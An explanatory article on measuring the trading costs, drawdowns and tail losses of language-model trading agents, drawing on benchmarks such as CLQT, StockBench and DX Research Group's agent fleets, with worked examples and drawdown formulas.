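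CLQT tests actual language models with a more detailed set of costs. By default, it charges 2 bp for the spread, 0.5 bp for commission and 1 bp for slippage, plus market impact from a square-root model. It can also charge daily interest and borrowing fees, but these never applied because the agents in the study could not borrow or go short. In the main backtest, five models each managed $1 million of large US stocks from June 2025 to June 2026 and could change their portfolios every two weeks. Each model worked in two setups, one with a fixed committee of specialised agents and one with a single agent that chose its own steps.

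One of the ten combinations rarely finished a round. The other nine had average returns of 12.6 to 28.6 percent after costs, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained about 27 percent. Only DeepSeek v3.1 in the committee setup beat the fund. Qu and Chen conclude that agents beat defensive alternatives such as bonds but don't clearly beat the index, and attribute the shortfall to the agents' more cautious portfolios.

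Trading costs were too small to explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite trailed the index. In a more detailed set of runs, the agent paid an average of $3,353 in costs over the year, about 0.3 percent of its starting account. It replaced only around 15 percent of its portfolio every two weeks, for a yearly turnover of about 4, compared with 200 for Agent A. Without these costs, it would still have trailed the index by about two percentage points.

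A stricter setting in the same benchmark shows how badly a cost model can go wrong. It charged 5 bp for the spread, 2 bp for commission and 5 bp for slippage, none of which looks extreme, and used a different impact model. Yearly trading costs rose to $411,154, and the account lost about 75 percent. The three charges total only 12 bp of traded value, so nearly all of the costs must have come from the impact model. Qu and Chen say the setting is miscalibrated and needs to be recalibrated before use.

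### Why simulated fills understate costs

Most results for trading agents come from backtests or practice accounts, in which software assigns each order a price. A simulated order doesn't use up anyone's offer, so it can't move the market. CLQT also used a practice account, so Qu and Chen had to assume the market impact, though they could check their spread and commission figures against the broker's simulated fills.

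Timing can make simulated prices too favourable as well. If an agent uses the day's closing price to decide what to buy, it normally can't buy at that price, because the market has closed by then. Some backtests allow this anyway. Yao and Zheng avoided the problem by forming each signal after the close and applying it to the next day's return. But they kept this timing fixed in every run, so their example doesn't measure how much a same-day fill would have inflated the results.

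Simulators may also fill orders that a real market would reject, fill only in part or leave waiting. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) compares assumptions about execution in a five-year backtest on the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether. With ideal execution, the reported return was 96.5 percent and no orders failed. A version with realistic execution and risk controls returned 13.6 percent and had 62 rejected orders, while buy-and-hold returned 14.3 percent. The risk controls may account for part of the difference between the two versions. In a separate stress test with long delays, only 61 percent of orders were filled.

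Simulations can also overstate costs. CLQT's commission of 0.5 bp comes to $10 on a $200,000 order, about ten times what the practice account charged. But a simulator that leaves out impact, delay and failed orders will usually understate costs, especially for agents that trade often, in large sizes or in thinly traded assets.

### Should a benchmark leave costs out?

Some researchers leave out certain costs on purpose. In *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026), language models write trading strategies as code, which a backtest then runs on two cryptocurrencies and five US stocks. The benchmark charges 10 bp each way but leaves out slippage and limits on liquidity, because Zhang and colleagues want to isolate the quality of the trading signals. They argue that slippage varies so much between assets and trading frequencies that a single model of it would add uncertainty without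 making the comparison fairer.

This is a reasonable argument for their design. The strategies use daily prices and can only be in or out of one asset at a time, so they can't trade every few minutes. A poor slippage model can also do damage, as CLQT's strictest setting did. But leaving slippage out sets it to zero for every strategy, which favours the ones that trade most.

Trading costs can reverse a ranking, as agents A and B show. Before costs, A earns more than three times as much as B. They tie at 5 bp, and at AlphaForgeBench's 10 bp A loses $1,400 while B earns $400. For the same reason, Xu and colleagues object to comparisons that ignore trading costs. Their objection also applies to several live benchmarks. By their account, LiveTradeBench leaves out fees and spreads, and DeepFund leaves out transaction fees. Qu and Chen say that Agent Market Arena scores its agents without transaction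 costs.

Costs proportional to traded value can reverse a ranking only if the agent that leads before costs also trades more. In *EvolveTrade* (2026), an agent that revises its own trading policy had the highest Sharpe ratio among the language-model methods in three of the test settings, and it kept all three leads after a 10 bp charge. It had lower turnover than its two closest comparison agents in all six test periods, so the charge reduced their returns more.

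The two versions being compared may also trade nearly the same amount. *The Price of Thought* (2026) tests whether more reasoning improves a model's trading, and repeats the comparison at costs from 5 to 50 bp. For a GPT model, one estimate of the difference between low and baseline reasoning effort was 3.53 bp a day at the lowest cost and 3.62 bp at the highest. The tenfold increase in costs barely changed the estimate because the two versions had similar turnover, and the result was inconclusive at every cost level.

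A benchmark that doesn't include all trading costs can compare signals fairly when the strategies trade similar amounts, but it can't show that any of them would make money. If it publishes each agent's gross profit and total traded value, readers can calculate the break-even cost and compare it with what their broker charges.

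## Drawdown: how far and how long an account falls

On costs alone, Agent B is the safer agent, because its costs could quadruple before its profit disappeared. Its main danger is a large fall in the account during the year. Return, turnover and break-even cost don't measure how the account rises and falls between the first day and the last, and an owner who watches $11,500 shrink to $9,000 may shut the agent down before the account can recover.

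### Measuring a fall and a recovery

The equity curve is the value of the account over time, open positions included. If Vₜ is the account's value at time t and Mₜ is its highest value up to then, the drawdown at time t is

drawdownₜ = (Mₜ − Vₜ) / Mₜ

The maximum drawdown is the largest percentage fall from a previous peak over the whole period. An account that climbs from $10,000 to $12,000, drops to $9,000 and returns to $12,000 has a maximum drawdown of 25 percent, although it was never more than 10 percent below its starting balance.

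Two further measures describe how long the fall lasts:

drawdown duration = date the account regains its peak − date of the peak

time to recovery = date the account regains its peak − date of the lowest value

If an account peaks on March 1, bottoms out on April 1 and regains its peak on July 1, the drawdown lasts four months, including three months of recovery. If the record ends before the account recovers, neither length is known yet. A report should still give the time since the peak, because leaving out unfinished drawdowns would remove some of the longest ones.

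Recovering from a loss takes a larger percentage gain than the loss itself, because the gain starts from a smaller balance. After a drawdown of d, the account needs a gain of

d / (1 − d)

to get back to its peak. That is 11 percent after a 10 percent fall, 25 percent after a 20 percent fall and 100 percent after a 50 percent fall. DeepSeek's fall from above $23,000 to $10,489 in the last week of Alpha Arena's first season was a drawdown of at least 54 percent, and the account would have needed a gain of about 119 percent to return to $23,000.

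The largest fall in dollars may not be the largest in percent. In *A Drawdown Formula for Stock Trading Via Linear Feedback*, Malekpour and Barmish give an example of an account that falls from $200,000 to $50,000 and, much later, from $10 million to $5 million. The later fall loses far more money, but the earlier one is the maximum drawdown in percentage terms, at 75 percent.

### The same twenty trades in three orders

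After costs of $10 a trade, Agent B's year consists of 16 gains of $190, three losses of $210 and one loss of $1,810. Every order of these trades ends at $10,600, but the drawdowns differ:

| Order of B's trades | Peak before the fall | Lowest value | Maximum drawdown | Back at the peak by year-end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight gains, all four losses, eight gains | $11,520 | $9,080 | 21.2% | No |
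| All four losses, then 16 gains | $10,000 | $7,560 | 24.4% | Yes, on trade 17 |
| Eight gains, the large loss, then a small loss after every second gain | $11,520 | $9,710 | 15.7% | No |

The account recovers within the year only from the deepest fall. In the other two orders, B ends the year 8 percent below its peak. The same records can therefore rank differently by depth than by duration, so a report needs both measures.

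B's trades can come in 19,380 orders, with maximum drawdowns from 14.6 to 24.4 percent. The drawdown is smallest when the large loss comes last, after the account has had all year to grow. If the order was a matter of luck, B's actual drawdown could have been anywhere in this range. Harding makes a similar point in *The pros and cons of drawdown as a statistical measure of risk* about two strategies with equal volatility. The one with the higher expected return has a considerable chance of showing the larger maximum drawdown, and if their expected returns are equal, each has a 50 percent chance of doing so.

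B's constant position size also speeds up its recovery. After the four losses, the account holds only $7,560, but B still puts $10,000 into each position by borrowing the difference. It needs 13 gains to get back to its starting balance, and would have needed 15 if it had cut its positions to the size of the account. The borrowing would also have made any further loss larger.

### Why a reported drawdown can be too small

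The table values B's account only when a trade closes. Suppose that, in the order with the 15.7 percent drawdown, the worst position was down $3,000 before its price partly recovered and B closed it at a loss of $1,800. The account would have fallen to $8,515, a drawdown of 26.1 percent. An agent that never closed a losing position could show no drawdown by this method, so the equity curve has to include open positions at their current prices.

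Infrequent valuations hide falls. If an account is worth $10,000 at Monday's close, $8,800 at noon on Tuesday and $9,700 at Tuesday's close, a daily record shows a drawdown of 3 percent and an hourly one shows 12 percent. Adding valuations to a record can raise its maximum drawdown but never lower it. Nouri (2006), in *Expected Maximum Drawdowns Under Constant and Stochastic Volatility*, therefore warns against comparing records with different valuation intervals. This matters most for leveraged agents, because a fall that a daily record misses can still trigger liquidation.

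Maximum drawdown also depends on the length of the record, because it can only stay the same or grow over time. An agent with six weeks of history may have a smaller maximum drawdown than an agent with a year simply because it has had less time to lose money.

### How far a random walk falls

Mathematicians have worked out how much difference the length should make. Suppose an agent has no skill and pays no costs, so that its account follows a random walk with zero drift, meaning no expected profit or loss. Magdon-Ismail, Atiya and colleagues (2004), in *On the maximum drawdown of a Brownian motion*, derived the average maximum drawdown for the continuous version of such a walk:

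expected maximum drawdown = √(π/2) × σ × √T ≈ 1.25 × σ × √T

Here σ is the annual volatility and T is the length of the record in years. The constant comes from a result that Nouri attributes to Douady, Shiryaev and Yor. The maximum drawdown of a driftless random walk has the same distribution as the walk's greatest distance from its starting point, in either direction. With a volatility of 1, that distance averages √(π/2) over one year.

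At 20 percent volatility, the expected maximum drawdown is

- over six weeks: 1.25 × 20% × √(6/52) ≈ 8.5%
- over a year: 1.25 × 20% × √1 ≈ 25%

If two agents have the same volatility, one that fell 9 percent in a six-week contest did no better at controlling its losses than one that fell 25 percent in a year.

These percentages are shares of the starting account, which suits an agent with constant position sizes. If the agent reinvests its profits, the formula applies to the logarithm of the account value. A logarithmic fall of D is a percentage fall of 1 − e^(−D). Malekpour and Barmish show that converting the average logarithmic fall this way gives an upper bound on the average percentage fall, which is about 8 percent for six weeks and 22 percent for a year.

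Leverage multiplies σ. If an account holds constant positions worth five times the account in an asset with 20 percent volatility, the account's volatility is 100 percent. Ignoring liquidation, its expected fall over six weeks is about 43 percent of the starting balance.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of Agent A's maximum drawdown. The profit or loss on each of A's trades has a standard deviation of $20, so if the trades are independent, the total for 1,000 trades has a standard deviation of $20 × √1,000, or $632. Even with no expected profit, A's average maximum drawdown would be about $790, or 8 percent of its starting account. B's maximum drawdown is at least 14.6 percent, whatever the order of its trades. A is therefore the safer agent on this measure, the reverse of the result for costs.

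Magdon-Ismail and colleagues show that, over long periods, the expected maximum drawdown grows with the logarithm of time if the drift is positive, with the square root of time if it is zero, and in proportion to time if it is negative. Scaling up the six-week drawdown of an agent with positive drift by the square root of time will therefore tend to overstate its drawdown over a long record. *Maximum Drawdown* (Magdon-Ismail and Atiya, 2004) proposes scaling rules for comparing funds with records of different lengths on measures such as the Calmar ratio, which divides return by maximum drawdown. MathWorks software includes a function that calculates the expected maximum drawdown.

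Even good investments have long and deep drawdowns. In *Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Drawdown for Brownian Motion with Positive Drift*, Bermin and Holm (2025) consider an asset much like the S&P 500, with a drift of 10 percent a year and a volatility of 20 percent. Over ten years, it has about a one in ten chance of a maximum drawdown greater than 52 percent. In the long run, the average time since its last peak is two years.

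Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, ask when a fall should make an owner doubt a strategy. They look at the drawdown an account is in at the end of a ten-year record, rather than the largest one in it. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, there is a 5 percent chance that the last peak was at least seven years ago. For a broad range of higher Sharpe ratios S, they find that 5 percent of final drawdowns exceed approximately

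depth: 1.5 × annual volatility / S

length: 2.14 years / S²

With a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 10 percent, the limits are a fall of 15 percent and a length of a little over two years. A drawdown beyond them may be bad luck, or the owner may have overestimated the Sharpe ratio. The random walk may also be the wrong model, for example because volatility changes or losses tend to follow losses. Rej and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate bad luck from an overestimated Sharpe ratio, but argue that it is still a useful warning.

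The speed of a fall can help identify its cause. In the random-walk model, deep drawdowns take time to build up. At a Sharpe ratio of 1.6, a drawdown at the 5 percent limit for depth is very unlikely to have taken less than about two months. If an agent loses that much in an afternoon, the more likely explanation is a sudden price jump, high leverage or a position that was far too large. The random-walk limits would then understate the risk of further losses.

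### Using more than the single worst fall

Maximum drawdown depends on just two points of the equity curve, a peak and a low. Conditional drawdown at risk uses more of the record. It measures the drawdown at every valuation and averages the largest values, usually the worst 5 percent.

B has only 20 valuations, one after each trade, so the worst 10 percent of its drawdowns are two values. Their average is 20.4 percent when the losses come in the middle of the year, 23.5 percent when they come first and 15.0 percent when the small losses are spread out. Expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst few percent of trades, would be the same in all three cases because it ignores the order of the trades. Conditional drawdown at risk is higher when losses come close together, so it reflects them as the owner experiences them. It is less sensitive than the maximum drawdown to a single valuation,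 but it still describes only one path.

Resampling estimates other paths the account might have taken. The simplest version shuffles the trades many times and calculates the maximum drawdown of each new sequence. It then reports the median and a bad case, such as the drawdown that only 5 percent of the sequences exceed. Shuffling doesn't change the final profit if position sizes are constant.

Another version, called the bootstrap, draws trades at random from the record and puts each one back before the next draw, so a trade can appear several times or not at all. For B, about 36 percent of the resampled years would contain no $1,810 loss, and about 26 percent would contain two or more. This gives a much wider and more realistic range of drawdowns than shuffling, because B won't necessarily have exactly one large loss every year.

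Both versions break up losing streaks, so the resampled drawdowns will be too small if an agent's losses tend to come together, as they do when it holds several similar positions in a falling market. Drawing blocks of consecutive days preserves some of these streaks. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used blocks of five trading days and 10,000 draws to estimate the uncertainty in differences between returns, and the same procedure works for drawdowns. None of these methods can produce a single loss larger than the worst one in the record, so they can't show the effect of a kind of crash the agent has not yet traded through.

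### Smaller falls in StockBench

*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models on 20 large US stocks from March 3 to June 30, 2025. In each of three runs, a model started with $100,000 in cash and made decisions once a day when the market opened. The comparison portfolio bought equal amounts of all 20 stocks at the start and held them. The simulation had no trading costs.

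The models' average maximum drawdowns ranged from 11.2 to 14.9 percent, compared with 15.2 percent for buy-and-hold. Their returns ranged from −2.8 to 2.5 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for buy-and-hold. Chen and colleagues conclude that language-model agents can manage downside risk effectively.

Holding cash could explain much of this result without any skill. The agents began with no stocks, while the comparison portfolio was fully invested from the start. US stocks fell sharply in early April, so an agent still building up its positions would have missed part of the fall. Holding 26 percent in cash would have reduced a 15.2 percent drawdown to roughly 11.2 percent, the best result in the test. Matching the worst of the 13 results would have required only 2 percent in cash. Each agent's average cash holding would show how much of the difference cash does not explain.

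Other results in the same benchmark weaken the case that the agents managed risk well. When Chen and colleagues separately tested the agents on the downturn from January to April 2025, every agent earned less than buy-and-hold. Holding cash should have helped in a falling market, so the agents' choice or timing of trades probably cost them money. From May to August, when prices rose, every agent beat buy-and-hold, which holding extra cash can't explain either.

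The differences in drawdown between models are also hard to interpret. The version of Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning had the smallest drawdown, and the reasoning version had the largest. Three runs over the same four months all include the same market fall, so they are little evidence of which version would have the smaller drawdown in the next one.

### A paper account that beat the index

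The trading system that Jia and colleagues built shows the opposite pattern, with a higher return and a much deeper fall. Its paper account, which traded simulated money through a broker, ran from March 11 to August 28, 2026:

| | Return | Maximum drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper account | 34.5% | 26.8% | 1.46 |
| SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 | 14.4% | 6.3% | 2.10 |
| QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 | 18.2% | 11.2% | 1.66 |
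| The account's first purchases, held unchanged | 18.5% | 11.2% | 1.67 |

Fixed rules, not a language model, directed these trades. The system has two language-model analysts, one for company news and one for the economy, but throughout this period the account used the rules that replace them when they are unavailable. The target portfolio was ten stocks whose prices had risen strongly over the previous one to three months. Each target position was capped at 25 percent of the account, but no rule limited how much could go into one industry. Early versions of the system could also borrow. The account built most of its lead over SPY in the spring and lost much of it in the summer.

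The account's greater risk explains most of the difference between its drawdown and SPY's. The published returns and Sharpe ratios imply an annual volatility of about 53 percent for the account and 14 percent for SPY. The account was almost four times as volatile, and its drawdown was a little over four times as large. A driftless account with 53 percent volatility would have an expected maximum drawdown of up to about 36 percent over the same period, so the account's 26.8 percent fall is not surprising.

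The extra return is less impressive after accounting for risk. An investor who had borrowed to hold about 2.4 times as much SPY would have earned roughly the same 34.5 percent before interest, with a drawdown of about 15 percent. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the account took more risk than its return required.

The unchanged basket, which held the stocks that the account bought on its first day of trading, had a drawdown less than half as large as the account's. The later changes to the portfolio made the account riskier, but Jia and colleagues can't say which ones, because the choice of stocks, their weights and the amount invested all changed together. The account also placed no trades for 17 sessions in March and April, so its path is a poor guide to how the rules would normally perform.

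In simulated replays of nearly the same period, the language-model analysts made almost no difference to the drawdown. It was 26.4 percent without them, 26.7 percent when they advised on the portfolio and 26.8 percent when one of them could also set the amount of cash. That analyst kept 5 percent in cash on nearly every date. The system returned 58.7 percent with that analyst setting the cash, and 59.0 percent under a fixed rule that held 5 percent in cash without calling a model.

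## When a few trades cause most of the losses

Agent B's drawdown comes mostly from one trade. That trade lost $1,800, which is 75 percent of B's gross loss, the total of all its losing trades. Neither B's 80 percent win rate nor its average profit of $30 per trade after costs shows this.

### Measures of concentration

The most direct measure is the share of the gross loss that comes from the worst few trades:

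loss share = losses on the worst k percent of all trades / losses on all losing trades

The worst 5 percent of Agent B's trades is a single trade, which caused 75 percent of its gross loss. If its four losses had been equal, that trade would have caused 25 percent. If Agent A's results before costs follow a bell curve with an average of $2.60 and a standard deviation of $20, its worst 5 percent of trades (50 trades) cause about 29 percent of its gross loss, and its worst 1 percent cause about 7 or 8 percent. These shares are roughly what to expect from an agent that trades often and has no unusually large losses.

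Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst few percent of trades or days. For the worst 5 percent of trades, it is $1,800 for B and about $39 for A. A makes 50 trades in the time B makes one, so it is fairer to compare single trades by B with blocks of 50 trades by A. The worst 5 percent of those blocks would lose about $160 on average, still less than a tenth of B's figure.

Value at risk, a related measure that banks use widely, shows only where the worst few percent of trades begin. Nineteen of B's twenty trades lost $200 or less, so its value at risk at the 95 percent level is $200. It would still be $200 if the largest loss had been $5,000.

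Skewness describes how lopsided the results are:

skewness = average of (x − x̄)³ / σ³

Here x is the result of one trade, x̄ is the average result and σ is the standard deviation, calculated by dividing by n. Cubing keeps the sign of each difference from the average and gives the most weight to extreme results. Symmetric results have a skewness of zero, and rare large losses make skewness negative. B's skewness is −3.5. The lower limit for n results is −(n − 2)/√(n − 1), so with 20 trades B's skewness could not fall below about −4.1, however large the worst loss was.

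The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated the open positions are, so it can warn of a large loss before one happens:

H = Σ wᵢ²

Here wᵢ is each position's share of the total value of all open positions. One position gives an index of 1, and ten equal positions give 0.1. The inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of positions. An account with half its money in one coin and a tenth in each of five others has an index of 0.30, or about 3.3 effective positions. The index ignores whether positions move together, so ten equal positions in coins that all fall at once still count as ten.

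| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Winning trades, before costs | about 55% | 80% |
| Loss share of the worst 5% of trades | about 29% | 75% |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% of trades | about $39 | $1,800 |
| Skewness | about 0 | −3.5 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.25 | 1 |
| Net profit without the worst trade | about $660 | $2,410 |

A's figures assume the bell curve, and its Herfindahl index assumes four equal positions open at a time.

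The last row shows how much of the result depends on one trade. Nothing in the record justifies calling the $1,800 loss a one-off and treating $2,410 as B's normal profit. It is more useful to consider a second large loss, which would turn B's $600 profit into a $1,400 loss if it replaced one of the gains. Removing the best trade is a good test for the opposite problem, where an agent's whole profit comes from one lucky trade. B passes that test easily, with $410 of profit left.

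### Selling insurance

Some strategies, such as selling put options, produce small steady gains and rare large losses by design. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, called the strike, until a set date. The seller collects a payment up front, like an insurer, and bears the loss if the price falls below the strike. Suppose an index stands at 100 and an agent sells a put with a strike of 93 for $1. If the index stays above 93, the agent keeps the dollar. If it drops to 80, the agent loses a net $12, as much as it would earn from a year of successful monthly sales.

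Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners to show how good this strategy can look. The fund started with $10 million and regularly sold puts on the S&P 500, with strikes about 7 percent below the index. Lo calculated its results from actual market prices between January 1992 and December 1999:

| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
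| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |

August and September 1998, when Russia's debt default frightened investors everywhere, account for about two thirds of the sum of the fund's monthly losses. The fund lost 18.3 percent in August and 16.2 percent in September. Lo notes that a real fund would probably have closed at that point and missed October and November, the two best months in the record. The total return of 2,721 percent therefore depends on the fund staying open after losses that would probably have closed it.

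An investor looking at the fund in July 1998 would have seen 79 months of results, with only two losing months and a worst monthly return of −2.8 percent. The fund would have looked safer than the S&P 500, whose worst monthly return over the same period was −5.3 percent.

Finance course notes titled *Tail Risk and Short-Term Capital Management* analyse another fund that sells puts, using only the months before it goes bust. Its Sharpe ratio is a very good 1.50, but its skewness is −8.3 and its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1 percent of months, is 37 percent. Both measures reveal the problem here because the record contains some bad months, but they would have revealed little about Capital Decimation Partners in July 1998.

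Selling options can be a reasonable strategy. *Option Strategies*, which uses data from 1985 to 2002, finds Sharpe ratios as high as 1.69 for strategies that sell options, and part of the return is payment for taking on a risk that other investors want to avoid. Lo compares selling options to catastrophe reinsurance. Reinsurers know what they could lose and hold reserves for it, but the owner of a trading agent may not know that the agent is selling insurance.

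An agent can take on the risk of selling puts without permission to trade options. Lo's second invented fund traded only shares, using borrowed money, and copied the effect of selling a put by buying more of a stock as it fell and selling as it rose. In one week, it increased its position in a stock from 5,850 shares to 33,013 as the price dropped from $40.25 to $36.50. A list of its holdings would show only ordinary shares. Robinhood's sample instruction to buy on every 2 percent drop also adds to a position as the price falls, but because it uses small fixed amounts and no borrowing, the customer can lose only what they have put in.

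### Doubling up after losses

Doubling the bet after each loss is a more extreme version of buying more as the price falls. Suppose an agent bets $100 on an even chance, doubles the bet after each loss and goes back to $100 after a win. Every sequence that ends in a win earns $100. If the agent starts with $10,000, six losses in a row cost it $6,300, and it can't afford the seventh bet of $6,400. The chance of six losses in a row is 1 in 64, so the agent earns $100 on 98.4 percent of its sequences and loses $6,300 on the rest. Its average profit is zero before costs.

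In *Doubling*, Brown and Steenbeek examined the trades of Nick Leeson, whose losses of $1.4 billion bankrupted Barings, a British bank, in 1995. They found that he bought heavily as prices fell and sold some of his holdings as they rose. They point out that a trader who doubles, or raises his bets after losing, typically has high returns and low volatility until a disastrous loss, so managers may trust him with more and more money. Barings could have limited the loss to about a quarter of the final amount by stopping Leeson one month earlier. His results looked good partly because of doubling and partly because he hid losses in a secret account.

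Brown, Gallagher and colleagues (2004), in *Double or Nothing*, separated the two effects with a simulation in which nobody cheats. A trader doubles up on an asset that behaves much like a stock index, with 24 chances to trade in a year, and fails after losing more than twice the initial position. The 99.61 percent of traders who survived the year had a Sharpe ratio of 1.96. Including the failures, the ratio was 0.05, compared with about 0.70 for holding the asset. If the risk were the same every year, an owner would wait about 177 years for an even chance of seeing such a trader fail.

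Doubling is easier to detect in individual trades than in returns. Brown and colleagues looked for it in the daily transactions of 40 successful Australian fund managers and found a consistent pattern in only a minority of them. The owner of a trading agent can check more simply by comparing its average position size after losses and after gains.

### Leverage and forced closing

Leverage can produce the same pattern even if every position is the same size. Suppose an agent buys with 20x leverage, takes its profit whenever the price rises 1 percent, and never closes a losing position. The exchange liquidates the position if the price falls about 4 percent. If the price moves at random, it reaches the profit target first about 80 percent of the time, because the liquidation price is four times as far away. An agent with no skill can therefore match B's win rate. Each win earns 20 percent of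 the collateral and each liquidation costs at least 80 percent, so the average profit before fees is zero at best.

Forced closing can also spread from one trader to another. In *Systemic Risk and Hedge Funds*, Chan, Getmansky and colleagues (2007) describe how falling prices reduce the value of the collateral behind leveraged positions, which leads lenders to withdraw credit and causes sales that push prices down further. Agents that run on the same model and hold the same coins could be especially exposed, because one agent's forced sale would lower the value of the others' collateral.

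### How long a record would have to be

B's result depends on how often its large loss occurs. If its other trades keep making money at the same rate, B breaks even when the $1,800 loss occurs about once every 15 trades. The record contains one such loss in 20 trades, which leaves little margin.

Lo gives a formula for the number of observations needed to estimate the probability p of a rare event with a standard error of s:

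N = p(1 − p) / s²

Estimating a probability of 5 percent with a standard error of one percentage point takes 475 observations. In Lo's example, the event happens in 5 percent of years, which means 475 years of data. B makes 20 trades a year and would need almost 24 years to make 475 trades. Even then, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish one loss in 20 trades from one in 15.

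A single year's results can also look far too good. In the resampling exercise, about 36 percent of B's years contained no large loss. In those years, B's average profit was about $2,500, which was 3.9 times its standard deviation. Across all years, the ratio was only 0.3.

### What happened to DX's two fleets

Researchers can observe rare losses sooner by studying many agents at once than by studying one. The September 2026 record by Barton and colleagues covers two fleets, both built by their own laboratory, DX Research Group.

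The first fleet, DX Terminal Pro, traded real money. The median account finished with about 49 percent of its money, and 16 percent of accounts made a profit. Every swap cost 2.3 percent, so about 15 round trips with the whole account would have halved it even if prices had never moved. These agents had no leverage and could not be liquidated, but they often traded together. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 episodes in which at least ten accounts sold the same token within ten minutes. The average overlap between two accounts' tokens rose from 30 to 47 percent during the event. A Herfindahl index calculated for each account would therefore have overstated how diversified someone who owned several of these agents was.

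In the second fleet, on Hyperliquid, customers created 500 to 599 agents, of which around 100 were active at a time. Most accounts held $10,000 of simulated money. Six of the 19 users also traded real money, in 5,035 fills of between $14 and $2,000. The paper is unclear on whether the fleet's total of 14,596 fills includes these. If it does, about two thirds of the fills were simulated. Barton and colleagues analyse real and simulated trading together, so the results don't show how the real accounts did on their own.

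The agents closed 6,400 positions between June 8 and July 24. Of these, 205 (3.2 percent) were liquidated under exchange rules or by the simulator, and they accounted for 74 percent of the gross loss. The fleet's losses were even more concentrated than B's, where the worst 5 percent of trades accounted for 75 percent of the loss.

The liquidations were also concentrated in one combination of settings. Agents that followed price trends and had the highest trading-frequency setting held about 11 percent of the positions but had 128 (62 percent) of the liquidations. The exchange or simulator liquidated about 18 percent of their positions, compared with a little over 1 percent of the rest. The group contained 70 agents, so a few bad ones can't explain this. Barton and colleagues conclude that owners choose the risk when they set up an agent. This is plausible, but owners weren't randomly assigned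 to settings, and those who chose this combination may also have given riskier instructions.

#### Leverage that ignored volatility

Barton and colleagues sorted the 6,400 positions into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had varied over the previous 24 hours:

| Group | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 30.8 bp | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −10.6 bp |
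| 2 | 49.2 bp | 5.0 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −34.3 bp |
| 3 | 70.3 bp | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −44.5 bp |
| 4 | 93.9 bp | 5.0 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −49.0 bp |
| 5 | 121.8 bp | 5.0 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −54.9 bp |
| Wildest | 175.2 bp | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −98.2 bp |

The median leverage was 5 in every group, although volatility was almost six times as high in the most volatile group as in the calmest. An agent with leverage of 5 in the calmest group would have needed leverage of about 0.9 in the most volatile group to take the same risk. Positions also tended to be larger in the more volatile assets.

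Even excluding liquidations, the median return fell from −8.5 bp in the calmest group to −53.6 bp in the most volatile, so liquidations don't account for all of the poor returns in volatile markets. The liquidation rate rose sharply over the first three groups and then levelled off, so volatility can't be the only cause of liquidations.

Owners' settings and instructions may be partly responsible for this. Each step up on the owner's five-level risk slider added about 0.4 to leverage. Agents also closely followed any leverage that owners specified in their written instructions. An agent that obeys an instruction to always use leverage of 5 will ignore volatility, however well the model can assess the risk.

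#### Losses without fees

Fees explain only part of the fleet's loss. At a common rate of 5.5 bp per side, the agents lost $217,000 between June 8 and July 26. Without fees, they would still have lost $148,000. The difference implies about $125 million of traded value, so the break-even cost was roughly −12 bp, meaning the exchange would have had to pay the agents about 12 bp each time they opened or closed a position.

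Poor exits may have added to the loss. Within 24 hours of opening, 43 percent of positions had been at least 3 percent ahead at some point, but about half of these closed at a loss. The agents could not necessarily have kept these gains, because the high point is only obvious afterwards and may sometimes have come after the agent sold.

#### Instructions and automatic orders

One attempt to reduce liquidations required agents to calculate and state the liquidation distance, which is how far the price could move before the exchange closed the position. Agents did so in 45 percent of the turns in which they opened a position, but it didn't change the size of their positions. The exchange or simulator liquidated 5.8 percent of the positions where the agent had stated the distance and 1.2 percent of those where it had not. Stating the distance probably didn't cause the extra liquidations. Barton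 and colleagues think agents tended to state it when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

Barton and colleagues compared the actual results with what the same positions would have returned under an automatic stop-loss at 2 percent and profit target at 4 percent. The automatic orders improved the average result by 39 basis points (bp) per position, with an uncertainty range of 21 to 57 bp when calculated by day rather than by trade. About 60 percent of the gain came from avoiding liquidations. Without the liquidated positions, the improvement was about 17 bp.

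The protective orders reduced the losses but didn't make the agents profitable. Of the 16 exit rules that Barton and colleagues tested, 11 clearly improved the results, but even the best one left an average loss of 9.5 bp per position. Stops can also fail. In one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. In a sudden crash, the price can jump past the stop before the order fills.

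Barton and colleagues also tested whether software could identify dangerous orders before they were sent. A statistical model that used 25 features and was allowed to flag one position in ten caught 57 of the 205 liquidations. Adding information from a small language model that had processed the written order raised the number caught to 71. About nine in ten of the flagged positions were false alarms, and nearly two thirds of the liquidations were still missed. Putting a stop on every position doesn't require predicting which ones will fail.

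#### How far to trust the record

Trading conditions in the simulator were more favorable than on a real exchange. It filled orders at the live price with no slippage, charged no funding, and liquidated positions roughly twice as late as Hyperliquid would. To keep a position open, an agent needed collateral of only 0.4 percent of the position's value, so with leverage of 5 it could withstand a price fall of almost 20 percent. If an exchange required 10 percent, for example, the same agent could withstand a fall of only about 11 percent. Real liquidations would therefore have come earlier and probably more often.

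The 205 liquidations are also a small sample for detailed comparisons, and they come from one summer on one exchange. On July 22, 86 of the 91 active agents used the same Qwen model, so the record provides little evidence of how other models would behave.

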